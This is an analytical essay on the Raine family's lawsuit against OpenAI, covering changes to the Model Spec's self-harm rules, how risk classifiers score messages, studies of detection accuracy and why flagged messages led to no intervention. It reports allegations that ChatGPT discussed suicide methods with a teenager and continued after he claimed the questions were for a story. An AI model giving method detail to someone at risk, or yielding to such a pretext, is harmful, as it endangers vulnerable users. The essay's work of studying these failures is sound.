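The allegation about February 2025 is weaker. In *Amended Complaint* (2025), a news alert publicizing the filing, the family's side asserts that OpenAI "downgraded" the ban to taking care and preventing "imminent" harm, so that ChatGPT could help with suicide as long as death wasn't happening at that moment. This misreads OpenAI's document, which kept the ban word for word and at the highest rank. The instruction about imminent harm was a separate entry, illustrated with gas leaks and a first attempt at using a chainsaw. Ostrovsky reported both that self-harm was missing from the disallowed list and that the ban remained elsewhere. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, also listed "Do not encourage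 self-harm" as a separate rule, after the classes of disallowed content.

Still, the February text gives the family's argument some support. It no longer listed self-harm beside weapons of mass destruction, and its heading about taking care suggests judgement where the old one suggested prohibition. It also changed the instruction that the model "should not" quit the conversation to "should never". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* presented the whole rewrite as a commitment to intellectual freedom "without arbitrary restrictions", with guardrails kept against real harm. The 11 April version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists "maximizing helpfulness and freedom" as its first general principle and minimizing harm as its second, although the numbering may not be a ranking. The lawyers summarize the mental health guidance as acknowledging emotion, reassuring and continuing to engage.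 Their summary is fair about acknowledging emotion and continuing to engage, but it omits the warnings against false reassurance and against normalizing harm.

None of this establishes a motive. OpenAI didn't mention engagement as a reason for either change, but a company with that reason would be unlikely to publish it. There was also a respectable clinical reason to abandon flat refusals, so that change is consistent with either motive. Internal messages could distinguish between the two, as could any tests OpenAI ran on how refusals affected the time people spent in the app. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a published commitment not to optimize for "non-beneficial time-on-site". OpenAI added the section containing that commitment in September 2025, after the Raines had sued, so it is poor evidence of what the company wanted in 2024.

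The Raines allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with Adam in detail and offered to help him write a suicide note. OpenAI's best argument from these texts is that every version of its rules prohibited this. But by making that argument, OpenAI would concede that ChatGPT fell far short of its own published standard. The family could then argue that the product was defective without proving that OpenAI had relaxed its rules.

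### The rise in Adam Raine's use

The family's lawyers put considerable weight on the timing of the February rewrite. By their figures in *Amended Complaint*, Adam had a few dozen chats a day in January 2025, and 1.6% of them contained self-harm language. In March, after the rewrite, he had 200 chats a day, and 11% contained it. In April he had 300 a day, and 17% did.

If these numbers are right, the boy was in rapidly worsening trouble and spending more and more of his day with ChatGPT. That makes it harder to believe that nothing in the pattern was detectable. But the numbers don't show that the new wording in February caused the rise. A teenager whose depression deepens may talk more, and talk more about suicide, under any set of rules, and one person's history can't show what he would have done under the old wording.

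Edelson PC's complaint alleges that ChatGPT was discussing suicide methods with Adam by January, so on the family's own account the most serious failure began earlier, under the May 2024 text. Publishing a new text also doesn't immediately change the model people are using. OpenAI says that training may lag behind updates to the Model Spec, and that it usually writes the document to describe behaviour up to three months ahead. The public record doesn't give a date for the February text reaching Adam's ChatGPT, if it did so at all before he died on 11 April.

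Seventeen per cent of 300 chats a day is about 50, but the same lawyers say OpenAI's systems were flagging a little over 20 messages a week for self-harm by April. These can't be counts of the same thing. The lawyers' category of "self-harm language" is presumably much broader than what OpenAI's systems flagged.

OpenAI could fairly easily test whether the rewrite made ChatGPT more likely to dwell on suicide. If it did, conversations about suicide should have become longer across many thousands of users soon after the new text entered training. If only Adam's became longer, that would suggest the cause was his own circumstances.

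### OpenAI's answers and Altman's post

OpenAI has mostly not answered questions about the changed guidance. When the amended complaint came out, Futurism asked why the company had made the change and whether it had consulted mental health experts. OpenAI sent condolences and a list of current safeguards, according to Harrison Dupré in *OpenAI Faces New Allegations in Teen's Death*. It didn't reply to Ostrovsky.

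In a court filing on 25 November 2025, OpenAI maintained that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT", that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The family alleges that ChatGPT used the word "suicide" more than 1,200 times and pointed Adam to the 988 line in only a fifth of those cases, Harrison Dupré reported. A fifth of 1,200 is 240, which is consistent with OpenAI's figure, so both sides' numbers could be accurate. A hundred referrals would show that the model often followed its instructions about offering help, but would not rebut the allegation that it broke its instructions about methods.

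On 14 October 2025, a week before the amended complaint, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had made ChatGPT quite restrictive out of caution about mental health. He said this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems, and that OpenAI could now safely relax the restrictions in most cases. ChatGPT would be able to act more like a friend for those who wanted it, and verified adults would get access to erotica. He said the aim of the friend-like behavior was not to maximize usage. The next day he added that OpenAI was not loosening any policies related to mental health.

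The family's lawyers cite the post in their news alert as proof that OpenAI "continues to degrade safety protections". But OpenAI strengthened its published rules on self-harm 13 days after the post, when it released the wider October text. The post better supports the narrower claim that Altman openly treated caution about mental health as something that reduced other users' enjoyment and should be relaxed once the company felt able to. It is also hard to see how a chatbot that acts like a friend on request fits with a new top-ranked section against emotional reliance.

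### Claude, Gemini and Meta AI

OpenAI has published a more detailed history of its self-harm rules than any other large provider, so the same accusation would be much harder to make against the others, or to rebut.

Anthropic's guidance for Claude is close to OpenAI's. The model should withhold methods, respond with care and point to human support. Under the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, Claude should direct people to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk, whatever developers instruct. Developers also cannot override the equivalent rule for OpenAI's models, which is to advise people in imminent danger to seek immediate help.

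Google's guidelines for Gemini mainly cover what the model may not produce, and don't specify how warmly it should treat the person asking. Google's reply to the Gavalas suit relies on Gemini's repeated hotline referrals, which is nearly the same defence OpenAI offers in the Raine case.

Meta's announced ban on its chatbots discussing self-harm with teenagers comes closest to outright refusal, and is roughly the policy the Raines accuse OpenAI of abandoning. It limits what the model can get wrong, but it also means that a teenager who doesn't want to phone a stranger can't discuss self-harm with the chatbot.

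### Telling a relaxation from a clarification

Taking one realistic message and working out which replies each version of a policy allows is more useful than comparing the wording alone, because a changed heading can overstate or understate how much the rules changed. OpenAI sets itself a similar standard in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, where it wrote that a reader should be able to produce an answer that another reader recognizes as "clearly inside or outside the lines".

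Every version of OpenAI's rules since 2022 has ruled out providing a self-harm method, so OpenAI did not relax its written policy on that point. The rules did change for a user who says "I think I might kill myself." In 2022 that message may have called for a refusal, but from May 2024 it called for a sympathetic conversation. This is a substantive change, whether one regards it as a relaxation or an improvement. The February 2025 rewrite kept the same approach to both messages. Judged by these two cases, most of that rewrite was reorganization and added detail.

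OpenAI can weaken a rule by lowering its level of authority, even if the wording stays the same. The self-harm ban stayed at the top level throughout. If OpenAI had moved it down to User level, any developer or user could have switched it off. The ban's authority rose slightly in September 2025, when OpenAI renamed the top level "Root" and placed it above the company's own system messages, which had previously carried equal authority.

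Worked examples often reveal more than the rule they illustrate, because in them a company commits to an answer on a hard case. The May 2024 draft and the February 2025 version both include an example about refusing advice on suicide, which is strong evidence of continuity. The October 2025 example about the user who has lost a job is evidence of tightening, because a reader could have argued that the earlier text allowed the model to name a shop. Outsiders should look for an example that disappears or a reply that moves from the bad column to the good one. Neither happened to the self-harm rule between February and October 2025.

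The published rules describe only what a company intends its model to do. A company can leave the text unchanged and release a far more permissive model, or tighten the text without changing anything users would notice. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a target that its models don't yet fully meet. The remaining check is to give the same conversations to the models from before and after a change and compare the replies. *SpecEval* (2025) offers one way to do this at scale, using one model to judge how well another's answers follow its developer's published specification. OpenAI released its own suite, Model Spec Evals, in March 2026. It covers as many of the document's assertions as possible with a small number of examples, so it could easily miss a failure that appears only after weeks of conversation, as the Raines say happened to their son.

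For this dispute, the comparison would have to use versions of GPT-4o from before and after February 2025, and test them with long conversations rather than single questions. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so outsiders can no longer run that test on the product Adam used. If OpenAI kept the old versions, it could still run the test, and so could experts if a court gave them access.

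## Detecting risk in messages and conversations

A provider's rules for replying to someone at risk are only useful if the system detects the risk. Sometimes the chatbot itself detects it from the conversation and may respond well. But showing a helpline banner, starting a human review or messaging a relative requires a signal that other software can act on, usually from a classifier.

### From text to flag

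A classifier splits a message into words or parts of words and converts each piece into numbers. A neural network combines these into one list of numbers representing the whole text, then turns the list into a score for each content category. The network was trained on examples that people had labelled. Whenever its score was far from the label, the training software adjusted the network slightly to bring the score closer.

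OpenAI's free moderation tool gives each category a score from 0 to 1, which OpenAI defines as the model's confidence that the input contains content in that category. The score does not measure how much danger someone is in. A plain statement about having self-injured years ago could score close to 1 because its subject is clear, while a veiled goodbye from someone about to act could score 0.2.

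OpenAI's moderation tool flags content that scores above a threshold, which needn't be 0.5. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer described an image flagged for violence at a score of 0.35. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and warns that developers who rely on the scores may have to recalibrate.

Lowering a classifier's threshold flags more risky messages but also more harmless ones. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its classifiers had underestimated the severity of some content and said it was tuning the thresholds. Tuning helps only if the missed content scored higher than most harmless content. If a dangerous reply and thousands of ordinary ones all score 0.1, no threshold will separate them, and the classifier itself has to improve.

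If an app displays a reply while the model is still generating it, the scores from OpenAI's tool arrive only after the reply is complete, when the user may already have read it. The tool can also flag a refusal or a supportive answer simply because it discusses self-harm, so some of the flags in a developer's log may come from appropriate replies.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of risky messages that a classifier flags. Specificity is the share of harmless messages that it does not flag. These two rates and the rarity of risky messages determine precision, the share of flags that are correct.

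This example again uses a million messages, of which 500 (0.05%) show suicidal ideation or intent. The error rates below are illustrative and don't describe any company's classifier.

| | 90% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 90% sensitivity, 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Risky messages found | 450 | 450 |
| Risky messages missed | 50 | 50 |
| False flags | 9,995 | about 1,000 |
| Precision | about 4% | about 31% |

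The less specific classifier raises about 22 false flags for every correct one, although both classifiers sound accurate. Even if it found all 500 risky messages, its precision would rise only to about 5%.

At 4% precision, a flag can justify an easy and harmless step, such as showing a helpline or having a more careful model write the reply. It can't justify phoning a user's family, because for every correct call, 22 other families would be called for no reason. Even at 31%, more than two in three calls would be mistaken. A flag at that level could reasonably send a conversation to a trained reviewer, if there are enough reviewers.

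Providers can filter out many false flags by checking flagged messages again. Suppose a slower, more capable model re-examines the 10,445 flags from the less specific classifier, keeps 90% of the correct ones and rejects 95% of the false ones. That leaves 405 correct flags and about 500 false ones, or roughly 45% precision. However, the system now misses 95 risky messages instead of 50. The second check may also do worse than this in practice, because different models often misclassify the same messages.

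Even a correct flag does not predict suicide. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, quotes Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre. He estimated that three or four of every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. The strongest predictors are past attempts and past self-injury, information most chatbots lack unless the user mentions it. A flag is therefore better evidence that someone may want help than that they are about to act.

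### The trade-off with real users

In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, most of them at Slingshot AI, audited 20,000 real conversations with the company's mental-health chatbot, Ash. The users had agreed to share their data. A language model checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Psychologists then read the conversations that the model had flagged but Ash's own classifier had missed.

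For the 10,000 conversations from September 2025, one positive judgement out of four sent a conversation to the psychologists. They read 276 and confirmed risk in 45, about 16%. This was more reading than they could sustain, so for the December batch the company required three positive judgements out of four. The psychologists then read 68 and confirmed risk in 35, about 51%. The stricter rule doesn't seem to have hidden any serious failures, since the judge had flagged at least three times each of the three September conversations that involved self-injury and ended without crisis resources.

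Stamatis and colleagues also had clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the automated results. Six contained suicidal thoughts or self-injury. The judge had flagged all six, along with five others, which gives a specificity of 99.2% and a precision of 54.5%. Because there were only six real cases, its true sensitivity could be as low as 54%.

That precision is far better than the 4% in the table, although the specificity is almost the same, because risk was more common on Ash, where it appeared in one conversation in a hundred. If the same judge, with the same error rates, scored a million items of which only 0.05% were risky, its precision would fall to about 6%. A company that makes a general chatbot therefore can't expect a precision figure from a mental-health app to hold for its own users.

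### Confidence is a poor guide to severity

A provider might hope to use one score to decide when to show a banner (at 0.3), alert a reviewer (at 0.6) or call for help (at 0.9). *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) tested whether OpenAI's moderation scores could support this. One author, a psychiatrist, rated 516 posts from a Reddit forum for suicidal people on four levels, from general mentions of suicide to an attempt or imminent danger.

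The scores separated the lower two levels from the upper two fairly well, with an F1 of 0.860. F1 combines precision and sensitivity, and a perfect result is 1. F1 for telling all four levels apart was only 0.395. The scores for neighbouring levels overlapped so much that no fixed threshold separated them cleanly. The better of two methods for converting scores into levels assigned the highest level to 69 of the 123 posts at the second-highest level and to 21 of the 54 that expressed only passive thoughts of death or general distress.

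General language models did better when their instructions defined each level in clinical terms. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.562 on all four levels. The comparison favours this approach somewhat, because the same psychiatrist wrote the definitions, the ratings and the instructions. The researchers also set OpenAI's thresholds by hand, and better ones might have narrowed the gap. But the weak result for the moderation scores is believable, because OpenAI built the tool to recognize a type of content and never claimed that it grades risk.

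Price is one reason not to run a large model on every message. Haiku cost $1.05 per thousand posts in this test. At that rate, a million messages would cost about $1,050, while rechecking only the 10,445 that a cheap classifier had flagged would cost about $11.

### One message, a conversation or several

Scoring each message separately is fast and simple, and Saltz and Leibowicz report that all the companies they compared do at least this. But errors add up. Suppose someone with no suicidal thoughts sends 100 messages in a week, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. If the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of her messages is flagged, and about an 8% chance that three or more are.

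This is a good argument for waiting for several flags before taking drastic action. Meta has such a rule for Facebook searches (Bell 2026, *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content*). But errors about one person tend to repeat, so a crime novelist can set off a classifier forty times in an afternoon. Someone who admits only once to having a plan, meanwhile, never reaches the threshold. How a provider combines flags also matters to the Raines' allegation about the 377 flagged messages.

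Scoring a conversation as a whole can show that a message is more or less serious than it looks alone. *SuiChat-CN* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied Chinese group chats on Telegram. After losing a game, one person wrote about dying, and a friend's next message made it clear that this was only frustration. Another person used a mild euphemism for death, and only the surrounding messages showed how serious it was.

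The measured benefit of context was smaller than these examples suggest. Wang and colleagues asked language models to sort chat segments into six risk classes, first with the surrounding messages and then with only the suspicious message. Without the surrounding messages, GPT-5's F1 score (out of 100) fell from 72.0 to 69.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 76.4 to 73.4, while GLM-5.1's rose slightly. In most segments, the single message seems to have contained much of the information, though the researchers call context essential. Chats with a chatbot may differ, since one person can talk to it for hours.

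### A safety layer that follows the conversation

*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026), a study by the health company Sword Health, tested a system designed for conversations that become risky gradually. The system is a layer outside the chatbot, so a provider can add it without retraining the model. A small classifier scores each user message along with everything before it. If it detects possible harm to the user or to others, a reasoning model checks whether the danger is real or whether the user is, for example, exaggerating or describing the past. If the danger seems real, the layer gives the chatbot clinical instructions for its next reply.

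The researchers used 200 patient profiles based on Reddit posts. A language model played each patient in conversation with GPT-5-chat or the openly available Qwen3.5-27B, with the layer either on or off. This produced 662 different conversations, and five licensed psychologists marked where risk appeared. A conversation counted as unsafe if at least one psychologist judged it unsafe.

The layer detected 92% of the unsafe conversations and correctly cleared 85% of the safe ones. It flagged only 57% of the individual user messages that the psychologists had marked, and left 96% of the others unflagged. Much of the gap between 92% and 57% came from late flags. Of 264 unsafe conversations, the layer first flagged 146 on the same message as the psychologists, 5 earlier, 37 one message later and 55 at least two messages later, and missed 21. A delay of two messages can matter a great deal if the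 user is asking about methods. But even when more than one psychologist saw risk in a conversation, they first marked it on the same message only 61% of the time.

The chatbots' replies were better than those the models produced alone. The estimated chance that a psychologist would judge the response to a crisis appropriate rose from 28% to 88% for Qwen and from 63% to 89% for GPT-5-chat.

None of the layer's false alarms were for self-harm; they all concerned harm to others. That is encouraging, but a few hundred conversations are too few to distinguish a false-alarm rate of zero from one of half a percent, which would mean 5,000 false alarms in a million conversations. The patients were simulated, and real people in a crisis may be less consistent. Only 47 of the conversations used to measure detection had 19 or more turns, so the study provides little evidence about someone who has talked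 to a chatbot every night for months. Areias and colleagues also did not separate suicidal intent from non-suicidal self-injury, or follow a user from one conversation to the next.

### OpenAI's safety summaries

On 14 May 2026, OpenAI announced safety summaries, which are short factual notes that let ChatGPT use a warning sign from one chat in later ones. If someone writes on Monday that she can't go on, ChatGPT can take that into account when she asks an ordinary-looking question about medicines on Thursday.

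A model trained for safety reasoning writes each note, and ChatGPT can then use the note to calm the situation, withhold details or suggest something safer. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a note, how much earlier context to include and how long the model should consider it. OpenAI doesn't say how many days it keeps the notes, or whether they fall under the 30-day limit that its *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* gives for copies of temporary chats.

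Users can't opt out of these safety uses by turning off memory or personalization, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. The help page explains how to review, correct and delete ordinary memories, but not safety summaries. This restriction makes sense, because a person planning suicide might delete the one record that would make ChatGPT more careful. But a novelist could also receive guarded answers because of a mistaken summary and never find out why. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so mistakes are probably a bigger concern than irrelevance.

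OpenAI reported that safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% in long single conversations and by 39% across several conversations. The 39% figure is for GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI didn't give the baseline for either figure, so the 50% improvement could mean going from 20% safe responses to 30%, or from 60% to 90%.

If the figures are relative increases in the share of safe responses, that share was at most 67% before the update in the long conversations and at most 72% across conversations, because the new share can't exceed 100%. These tests were deliberately difficult, so the model presumably did better in ordinary use. The summaries probably contributed little to the 50% gain, since the model already has the earlier messages within a single conversation. The gain more likely comes from training the model to make better use of those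 messages.

OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries. It gave no figures for how often the system writes a summary about someone who isn't at risk, or fails to write one about someone who is.

### Detection at other companies

Anthropic's classifier flags fiction about suicide as well as possible suicidal ideation, so many of its flags will concern people who are in no danger. That is reasonable while a flag only brings up a helpline banner, but the same flags would be a poor basis for alerting another person. Anthropic's post on well-being gives no figures for the classifier's sensitivity or precision. The Anthropic protocol describes automated detection only in the company's consumer application, so people who use other businesses' products built on Claude may not be covered.

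In *An update on our mental health work*, from April 2026, Google says it shows a "Help is available" panel when a conversation suggests that someone may need mental-health information. When there are signs of a possible suicide or self-harm crisis, it shows a simpler display that connects the user to a hotline with one touch. Choosing between these responses requires a system that can grade risk at least roughly, which OpenAI's moderation scores did badly in the test by Krishnan and colleagues.

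In July 2026, Meta announced in *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations With Meta AI* that it would tell parents who use Instagram's supervision tools if their teenager discusses suicide or self-harm with its chatbot. It is also building ways to alert first responders when someone appears to be at imminent risk. Discussion of suicide or self-harm is a broad standard that a content classifier can probably apply. Imminent risk is rarer and harder to recognize, and a false alarm could send emergency workers to someone's home.

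Saltz and Leibowicz compared six AI companies and found that the companies documented their detection methods much less consistently than their general policies. They concentrated on general-purpose chatbots and left out Character.AI, where a classifier would find risk especially difficult to detect because a threat of suicide may be part of the story, the user's own, or both.

### Coded language, other languages and images

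People often avoid direct words for suicide, out of shame or because they expect a filter to block those words. In the data that Wang and colleagues collected from Telegram groups about suicide, 37.6% of the high-risk samples contained only indirect signals, such as slang, abbreviations, euphemisms and sound-alike words. A filter that looks only for explicit terms would miss these. The real share may well be higher, because the researchers searched for risky messages using a list of known signal words and could easily have missed slang that wasn't on it. However, members of these groups may use more coded language than people talking to a chatbot.

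One Ash user had explained a private code of symbols and colours for self-harm and levels of risk. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag the messages, but the chatbot recognized the meaning and offered crisis resources. Stamatis and colleagues found 80 conversations with confirmed risk that the classifier had missed, and the chatbot had offered crisis resources in 77 of them. A provider that relies on its classifier alone has no backup when the classifier misses a risk. But the chatbot's reply doesn't by itself raise a flag, so any later step that depends on a flag still won't happen.

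The evidence is thinner for languages other than English. OpenAI says its latest moderation model is more accurate across forty languages than its predecessor, but its information for developers doesn't give self-harm accuracy for each language. Krishnan and colleagues tested only English posts, and Saltz and Leibowicz also focused on English. Yet according to the World Health Organization figures they cite, 73% of suicides occur in low- and middle-income countries, where many people would write to a chatbot in another language. Translating messages into English first may not help much, because a euphemism can look innocent when translated literally.

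Images and audio are another gap. A user might upload a photograph of fresh cuts or of a handwritten goodbye note and type only "what do you think?" OpenAI's moderation tool scores images for all three of its self-harm categories, but OpenAI has published accuracy figures for those categories only for text. The tool doesn't accept audio, although OpenAI says its own classifiers do. A developer with a voice app can transcribe the speech and score the transcript, but this loses slurred words, crying and long silences, which a person on a crisis line would notice immediately.

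## When a flag leads to no intervention

Adam Raine's parents allege that software flagged hundreds of self-harm messages in his ChatGPT conversations and that OpenAI did nothing about them. The family's law firm, Edelson PC, counts 377 flagged messages between September 2024, when Adam began using ChatGPT regularly, and his death on 11 April 2025. It says that 181 of these scored above 50% and 23 above 90%, and that the weekly number rose from two or three in December to over 20 by April.

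The other 196 flags scored 50% or less, so the software must have used a threshold below 50%. The lawyers don't say who wrote the flagged messages. By their count, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, so many of the 377 could be ChatGPT's replies. Some could be replies urging him to get help, since OpenAI's moderation tool can flag a supportive answer solely because of its subject.

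The lawyers also cite OpenAI's documentation for the claim that the tool detects self-harm content with "up to 99.8% accuracy". Accuracy means very little for content this rare. If 0.05% of messages show suicidal thoughts or intent, as OpenAI has estimated, a tool that never flagged anything would be right 99.95% of the time.

### Live scores or a later analysis

Much of the family's argument depends on when the software produced these scores. If OpenAI's systems scored Adam's messages as he sent them, the company had a record of his decline while there was still time to act. If somebody ran the chat logs through a classifier after he died, the scores still support the serious charge that OpenAI could have detected his decline, but they aren't evidence that its systems did.

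Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI's technology analysed every message and image and tracked the crisis "in real-time". However, Adam's parents plead everything outside their own experience "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for what plaintiffs believe but can't yet prove at first hand. OpenAI does run classifiers on ChatGPT conversations to block replies, so it is plausible that it scored Adam's messages as he sent them, but these particular numbers may have another origin.

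Several details suggest that the figures were calculated later. They were already in the original complaint of 26 August 2025, and *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) quoted them from it the same day. Plaintiffs normally get a company's internal records through discovery, the exchange of evidence after a suit is filed, so the lawyers probably hadn't seen OpenAI's own logs by then. They had Adam's account data, which they shared with The Washington Post, according to Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*. OpenAI's moderation tool is free, so anyone with the chats could have scored them.

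The lawyers' wording supports the same conclusion. They write that the score for Adam's last photograph came from the moderation tool, which OpenAI makes for outside developers. They also write that an analysis of whole conversations "would have revealed" warning signs, which suggests that OpenAI's systems had not already done one.

The most likely explanation is that someone working for the family computed at least some of the scores after Adam's death, but this is far from certain because OpenAI may well have kept its own. OpenAI neither disputes nor explains the scores in its post about the lawsuit, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025).

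According to that post, OpenAI filed the chat transcripts under seal. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. Anyone with the full text could run it through the September 2024 version of the tool and check whether it again produces 377, 181 and 23. An exact match would suggest that the lawyers had done the same. If OpenAI's server logs record when each score was made, they would settle the question.

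### What simple alert rules would have done

The September 2024 tool existed for almost the whole period, so even scores from a later analysis can show roughly which alert rules would have identified Adam. But it is easy to find one boy in hindsight, and a rule in actual use has to run on every user.

The figures below are illustrative. They assume 800 million weekly users who each send 20 messages a week, or 16 billion messages in total. They also assume that one harmless message in 1,000 scores above 50%, and one in 100,000 scores above 90%. For the weekly count, the assumption is that one user in 100,000 collects ten flags for a harmless reason such as writing crime fiction. Each reviewer is assumed to work 40 hours a week and spend five minutes on each alert.

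| Rule | On the Raine figures | False alerts a week | Full-time reviewers for those alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score above 90% | 23 messages qualify | 160,000 | about 330 |
| Any score above 50% | 181 messages qualify | 16 million | about 33,000 |
| Ten flags in a week | Fires by April, probably earlier | 8,000 | about 17 |

All three rules would have fired, but the timing matters. The lawyers give no dates for the high scores, so the 90% rule might have fired in December, before the first suicide attempt the family describes on 22 March, or only in Adam's last days.

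A limit of ten flags a week would almost certainly have been reached before April, and quite possibly before 22 March. There are about 19 weeks between 1 December and 11 April, so 377 flags would average 20 a week. A steady climb from two or three a week to 20 would produce only a little over 200, so some weeks must have had far more than 20 flags, unless many of the 377 came before December.

A weekly count of flags also catches people who simply talk a lot. The lawyers say that Adam and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day, or about 4,550 a week. At that volume, a tool that wrongly flags one message in 450 would flag someone in no danger about ten times a week. It would be better to require at least one very high score as well, or to look at the share of messages flagged. A reviewer would still have to read the conversation, because the moderation scores measure how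 clearly a text is about self-harm and are a poor guide to how much danger the person is in.

False alerts are only part of the workload. Based on OpenAI's October 2025 estimate, even a flawless classifier would find about 1.2 million people a week with explicit signs of planning or intent. Spending five minutes on each would take 100,000 hours a week, or 2,500 full-time reviewers. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), which would raise these totals by about an eighth.

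A rule that covers every score above 50% could at most trigger a helpline message, and ChatGPT was already giving Adam those. But a company of OpenAI's size could probably afford a review queue for people with many flags in a week and at least one very high score. The cost of acting on a single flag doesn't justify having no plan for someone with hundreds. The queue would still miss a person who mentions a plan only once.

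### What the flags were connected to

A flag triggers only the actions the provider has set up for it. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it used its classifiers to block unsafe replies. Blocking a reply keeps a dangerous answer from the user, but it doesn't tell anyone that the user is in danger. eWeek reported that ChatGPT could not alert people or the authorities to an imminent risk of self-harm.

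The Raines allege that the blocking failed too. According to Edelson PC, OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with Adam, although ChatGPT refuses to supply the full text of a copyrighted book and once refused to make him a picture of a public figure. This comparison shows that OpenAI could build a hard stop where it wanted one. A stop might not have worked as well here, because a request for a whole book is much easier to recognize than a person in danger, and ending the conversation can itself leave that person worse off. The comparison is stronger for ChatGPT's replies, because a detailed description of a suicide method is fairly easy to recognize and OpenAI's rules already forbade it.

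The chatbot also seems to have understood Adam's messages. On 10 March, in an exchange the lawyers quote, ChatGPT told Adam that what he described was suicidal ideation, and after he disclosed more, it called this "active" ideation. That was twelve days before the first attempt the family describes. If any other software processed that reply, no intervention followed.

This failure is frustrating because the model had already done the hard part, which was identifying the risk. A provider could let the model raise an internal alert whenever it identifies one, and would then depend less on a small classifier that sees much less of the conversation. The model would also make mistakes, so its alerts would need checking like any others.

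### Low scores and lost context

The lawyers say the moderation tool scored Adam's last photograph 0% for self-harm, although the family alleges that the image showed what he had prepared. A classifier trained on pictures of injuries might detect only household objects in such an image. ChatGPT had the conversation as context, and the family says it recognized what the picture meant.

The threshold tuning that OpenAI announced in August 2025 might have helped with a message that scored 40%, but it can't help with a photograph that scored zero. To detect the risk in the photograph, OpenAI would need to give the classifier the surrounding messages or use a better classifier.

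The lawyers treat two systems as one here. They write that OpenAI's image recognition correctly identified injuries in photographs Adam had sent in March and early April. But the recognition they quote appears in ChatGPT's replies, while the 0% figure comes from the moderation tool. A provider's model can recognize what a picture shows even when its classifier doesn't, and if only the classifier can trigger an intervention, the model's recognition won't lead to one.

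Context can also disappear between conversations. Edelson PC maintains that OpenAI's technology could analyse whole conversations for patterns of risk, but gives no evidence that OpenAI used it that way on ChatGPT. OpenAI's August post suggests that the company wasn't doing so reliably. OpenAI said it was still researching how to make the model respond appropriately when a user expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later opens another.

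Before Adam died, ChatGPT could carry facts from one chat to the next. According to the lawyers, its memory feature had recorded that Adam was 16 and that he called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline". OpenAI described the feature as a way to tailor replies to the user. It did not announce safety summaries, which do something similar for signs of danger, until May 2026.

### A fictional reason for asking

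The family alleges that ChatGPT gave Adam information about methods after he said his questions were research for a story. In the exchange the lawyers quote, ChatGPT had itself raised creative writing as a possible reason for asking. When Adam asked for more detail, it resisted at first and offered crisis resources, but continued after he said the questions were for a story.

According to the family, the fictional reason changed the model's reply. The lawyers give no risk scores for these messages, so we don't know whether it also lowered a score. Some classifiers flag fiction about suicide as readily as a real disclosure, so the software may have flagged every one of these messages while the model replied as if they were about an invented person.

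Edelson PC blames OpenAI's behaviour rules, which it says told the model to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users what they intended. Assuming good intentions is reasonable for most questions, and a novelist would rightly resent being treated as a patient. But in Adam's case there was a great deal of evidence against that assumption. By this exchange on 21 March, he had told ChatGPT plainly that he was suicidal. Given those earlier messages, the model should have treated fiction writing as a very unlikely explanation.

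A simpler remedy is for the model to withhold workable detail about methods whatever reason the user gives. It then doesn't have to work out who is telling the truth, and the fictional reason gains the user nothing. OpenAI's later technique of safe completion, which judges the answer instead of the user's intent, is meant to work in roughly this way.

### Referrals with no next step

ChatGPT responded to many of Adam's messages about suicide by pointing him to help. His father saw helpline messages "again and again" when he read the chats, according to a New York Times article in the AI Incident Database. The Washington Post's analysis of the account found 74 warnings against suicide, Free Press Journal reported. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times. OpenAI's count includes suggestions that he turn to "trusted individuals" as well as crisis services, as Carrier Management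 (2025) reported, which may be why it is higher.

By either count, ChatGPT followed this part of its instructions dozens of times. But whether the earlier referrals had worked seems to have made no difference to what happened next. The conversation continued after the seventieth referral, as it had after the first and the tenth. A monitoring system that checked only whether the model had offered a helpline would have recorded success each time.

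Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told PolitiFact that mentioning a hotline and then continuing the conversation does not interrupt harmful engagement (Tuquero, 2025). That seems right for someone who has ignored the hotline many times. Repeated referrals have some use, but a crisis counsellor whose suggestion had failed several times would try something else as well, such as asking whether someone in the house could sit with the caller. OpenAI has not described any point at which ChatGPT would have changed its approach with Adam.

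### No reviewers and no outside contact

In its August 2025 post, OpenAI described a team that read flagged conversations, but only those of users who were planning to harm others. OpenAI didn't say that it had no such team for self-harm, and it published the post four months after Adam's death, so the post is indirect evidence about April. Still, if a self-harm team had existed, the post was the obvious place to mention it.

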